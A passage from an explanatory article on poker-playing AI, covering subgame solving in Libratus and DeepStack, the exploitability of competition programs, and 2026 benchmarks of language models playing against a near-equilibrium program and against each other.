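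However, missing bet sizes were not the main weakness of the programs that entered competitions. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's 2014 entry, lost 479 to an opponent that used only the sizes it had planned for, and 468 to one that used all 56 sizes. A program with limited memory had to either group hands together or plan for fewer bet sizes. Hyperborean's designers had grouped hands, so it often misjudged its own cards.

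These weaknesses hardly showed in competition. The top three programs of 2016 finished within 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands of each other, while every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested was exploitable for more than 318 big blinds per 100 hands. They tested two programs from 2016, Act1 and Slumbot. Act1 was less exploitable but had lost to Slumbot.

### Solving the position during play

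A program can work out a separate answer to a bet of 101 dollars while the hand is in progress, instead of treating it as a bet of 100. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes a method in which the program adds the unexpected bet to its model of the game and solves the part of the game that follows. The program repeats this if the opponent later makes another bet that isn't in the model.

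The program's plan doesn't cover this bet, so it doesn't show which hands the opponent would make it with. The program therefore searches for a response that leaves the opponent no better off than if she had chosen a planned size. In Ben's case, the planned sizes earn Ann at most an extra 90 chips with her winning hands and nothing with her bluffs. By Cutler's limits for bets below the maximum, Ben can keep her from earning more by calling a bet of 300 between 25 and 30 per cent of the time.

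Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used this method in January 2017 to win a 120,000-hand match against four leading professionals, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. It started with a plan for the whole game, detailed for the early rounds and approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached a later round, Libratus solved that part of the game again in finer detail.

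Libratus also analyzed the bet sizes its opponents chose. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it used them to find weaknesses in its own strategy and avoid becoming exploitable, rather than to exploit its opponents' mistakes. It therefore adapted by moving closer to equilibrium.

In *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session, Sandholm and Brown said that people can manage only one or two bet sizes, typically between half the pot and the whole pot, while the program could balance about ten. The extra sizes may be worth more against people than in the random-number games, because people could misjudge an unfamiliar bet much as a program with only a few bet sizes does.

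DeepStack, developed at the University of Alberta, solved every position it reached instead of following a complete plan. It looked only a round or so ahead and used neural networks to estimate the value of the resulting positions. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that it beat a group of 33 professionals by 49 big blinds per 100 hands in late 2016, after an adjustment for luck. Only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and awarding prizes only to the top three may have encouraged some to gamble.

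DeepStack's own first bet in a position was usually half the pot, the whole pot or all-in. The opponent from Lisý and Bowling's test could not exploit it, losing 78 even when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. In separate tests that gave DeepStack three different sets of bet sizes, the opponent lost 48, 38 and 41. DeepStack could safely use just a few sizes because it could respond properly to any size its opponent bet.

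The choice of which few bet sizes to consider did affect the accuracy of the program's calculations. Its designers solved 100 random positions from the last betting round using various sets of sizes, then compared the results with those from a much larger set. With only one size allowed besides all-in, a pot-sized bet gave less than half the total error of either a half-pot bet or a bet of twice the pot. The pot is also the best single size in von Neumann's game. Allowing a half-pot bet as well as a pot-sized one increased the error, so considering more sizes doesn't always improve accuracy.

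### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

Language models are not trained specifically for poker, but their training data includes a great deal of writing about it. Provost and colleagues tested several in March 2026 against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium by solving positions during play. Each model played 5,000 hands with stacks of 200 big blinds. *PokerSkill* tested two newer models against the same opponent in April and May, and also gave three models its written rules. The table shows results in big blinds per 100 hands, adjusted for luck.

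| Model | Without the rules | With *PokerSkill*'s rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | – |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | – |

Neighbouring models mostly differ by less than the margin of error, but models have clearly improved since GPT-4, which would have lost far less by always folding. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the best ones probably play better now than these figures show.

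Some of the losses came from misreading cards rather than from poor strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. In an example quoted in *PokerSkill*, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours, but its written reasoning described a king and a queen with no pair.

The rules in *PokerSkill* deal with such errors by having ordinary software read the cards. They also give each type of hand one budget for betting and another for calling. Every bet uses up part of the budget, and larger bets use up more, so a player with a middling pair can call one or two bets but not a series of large ones. The language model then chooses among the actions the rules still permit. The rules and the model did better together than either did alone. Always taking the first permitted action, without the model, lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5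 without the rules.

### What a fixed opponent leaves unpunished

The benchmark can't measure how well either side adapts, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents and the models played each hand without a record of earlier ones. Provost and colleagues also point out that the benchmark penalises actions an equilibrium player would never take, but not good actions taken at the wrong rate, such as bluffing too often.

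Provost and colleagues suspect that the models make many errors of the second kind. Facing an opening raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could fold most hands when it re-raised, and would know that it rarely had a very strong hand when it called. Provost and colleagues also think the models are easy to exploit because the models randomise so little.

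A player who doesn't randomise doesn't necessarily lose much, though. In *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) studied eight last-round positions from Libratus's match against the professionals. In each one, they found a strategy without randomness that guaranteed at least 98 per cent of the position's value, even against an opponent who knew the strategy. The bettor in von Neumann's game doesn't need to randomise either. GPT-5.3's re-raises are revealing because it makes them only with strong hands, and it could fix this without randomising by always re-raising certain weak hands as well.

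Nobody has calculated how much a best response would win against these models. Their modest losses to a near-equilibrium program don't show that the amount is small, because the 2016 competition programs were extremely exploitable despite having close results against each other.

### Did the models adapt to each other?

The poker tournament in Game Arena, a project of Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, gave language models a better chance to adapt. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had ten of the models available in February 2026 play each other in pairs. Each played about 180,000 hands, in episodes of 100. Within an episode, a model could read the full history of earlier hands, including the cards its opponent had folded. Its instructions were to start from equilibrium play and depart from it to exploit the opponent's habits. The models played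 each series of deals twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

The table shows the results in big blinds per 100 hands and how the models tended to play before any shared cards appeared. An opening raise is a raise by the small blind, who acts first. The last two columns show how the big blind responded to it.

| Model | Result | Makes an opening raise | Folds to one | Re-raises |
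|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

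GPT-5 mini accounted for about two thirds of all net losses, which means much of the winners' profit came from one weak player. Frequent raising doesn't explain success, since the best and worst models both raised with more than nine hands in ten.

A model can profit from an opponent's habit without adapting to it. GPT-5 mini lost most of its matches, but it won 65 per cent of those against Gemini 3 Pro and 55 per cent of those against Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that folded most often to an opening raise. It raised so often overall that it must have raised often against nearly every opponent, so these wins don't show that it adapted.

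Grok 4 is a similar case. It had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it won 90 per cent of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high overall result mainly to exploiting weaker opponents with frequent re-raises. But their figures are averages over all hands, so they don't show whether Grok 4 adapted to those opponents or re-raised at the same rate from the first hand of every episode.

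To separate adaptation from general skill, one could compare the early and late hands of each episode, or hide the history from the models, as *AlphaExploitem* did with its program. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report neither comparison. An episode is long enough to reveal only large differences. The test that took 85 bets to detect a moderate calling habit needs about ten opening raises to distinguish Gemini 3 Pro's folding rate from GPT-5.2's, but more than 150 to distinguish Claude Opus 4.5's from Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Each player is the small blind only 50 times in an episode. Seeing the folded cards should make both differences easier to detect.

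### Habits at a larger table

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models change their betting when their opponents change. They seated six copies of the same model at a table, then six different models, and ran 30 sessions of 100 hands in each setting. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 voluntarily put money into the pot in about 45 per cent of hands, while the three most cautious models did so in 18 to 23 per cent.

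Four of the six models played about as many hands at the mixed table as they did against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4, the loosest, entered and raised more pots at the mixed table, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tightest, entered and raised fewer.

Fixed strategies could produce both of these changes, even though they look like adaptation. At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 faced opponents who entered fewer pots than its copies did, so it would more often act before anyone had raised. A player with a fixed strategy would then enter more pots. Gemini 3.1 Pro faced more active opponents than its copies, so with a fixed strategy it would fold more often. To show adaptation, the models would have to act differently with the same cards after the same betting.

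Rong and colleagues also raised the big blind from 10 chips to 200 while keeping the starting stacks at 1,000. Most models entered fewer pots, GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The researchers describe these changes as adjustments to risk. But larger blinds also mean more chips to win, so playing fewer hands isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Near-equilibrium play and exploitation compared

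Two opponents have each played against a near-equilibrium program and an exploiter with access to their strategy. The table compares the winnings in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every bet | 241 | about 5,000 |
| Slumbot | 19 | at least 402 |

In both cases, the exploiter earned about 20 times as much. The figure of 5,000 is the calculated result of the best response to a player who always calls. The Slumbot figures are for versions from different years. Lisý and Bowling tested the 2016 version, and GTO Wizard AI played the version that won the 2018 competition.

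The exploiter could look up how Slumbot would play every hand, so a player who had to learn this from experience would earn less. Knowing DeepStack's strategy didn't help the exploiter, because DeepStack made too few large errors for such a simple method to find.

Three language models played both against other language models in Game Arena and against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program, and they ranked differently in the two tests. Grok 4 did best of the three in Game Arena, winning 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but worst against GTO Wizard AI, losing 60. Claude Opus 4.5 won 18 in Game Arena and lost 22 against GTO Wizard AI, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15 and 30, respectively. Grok 4's aggressive style may win more from weak players and lose more to a strong one. But the tests also used different instructions and stack sizes, and Grok 4's loss has a margin of error of about 15, so the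 change in ranking is only suggestive.
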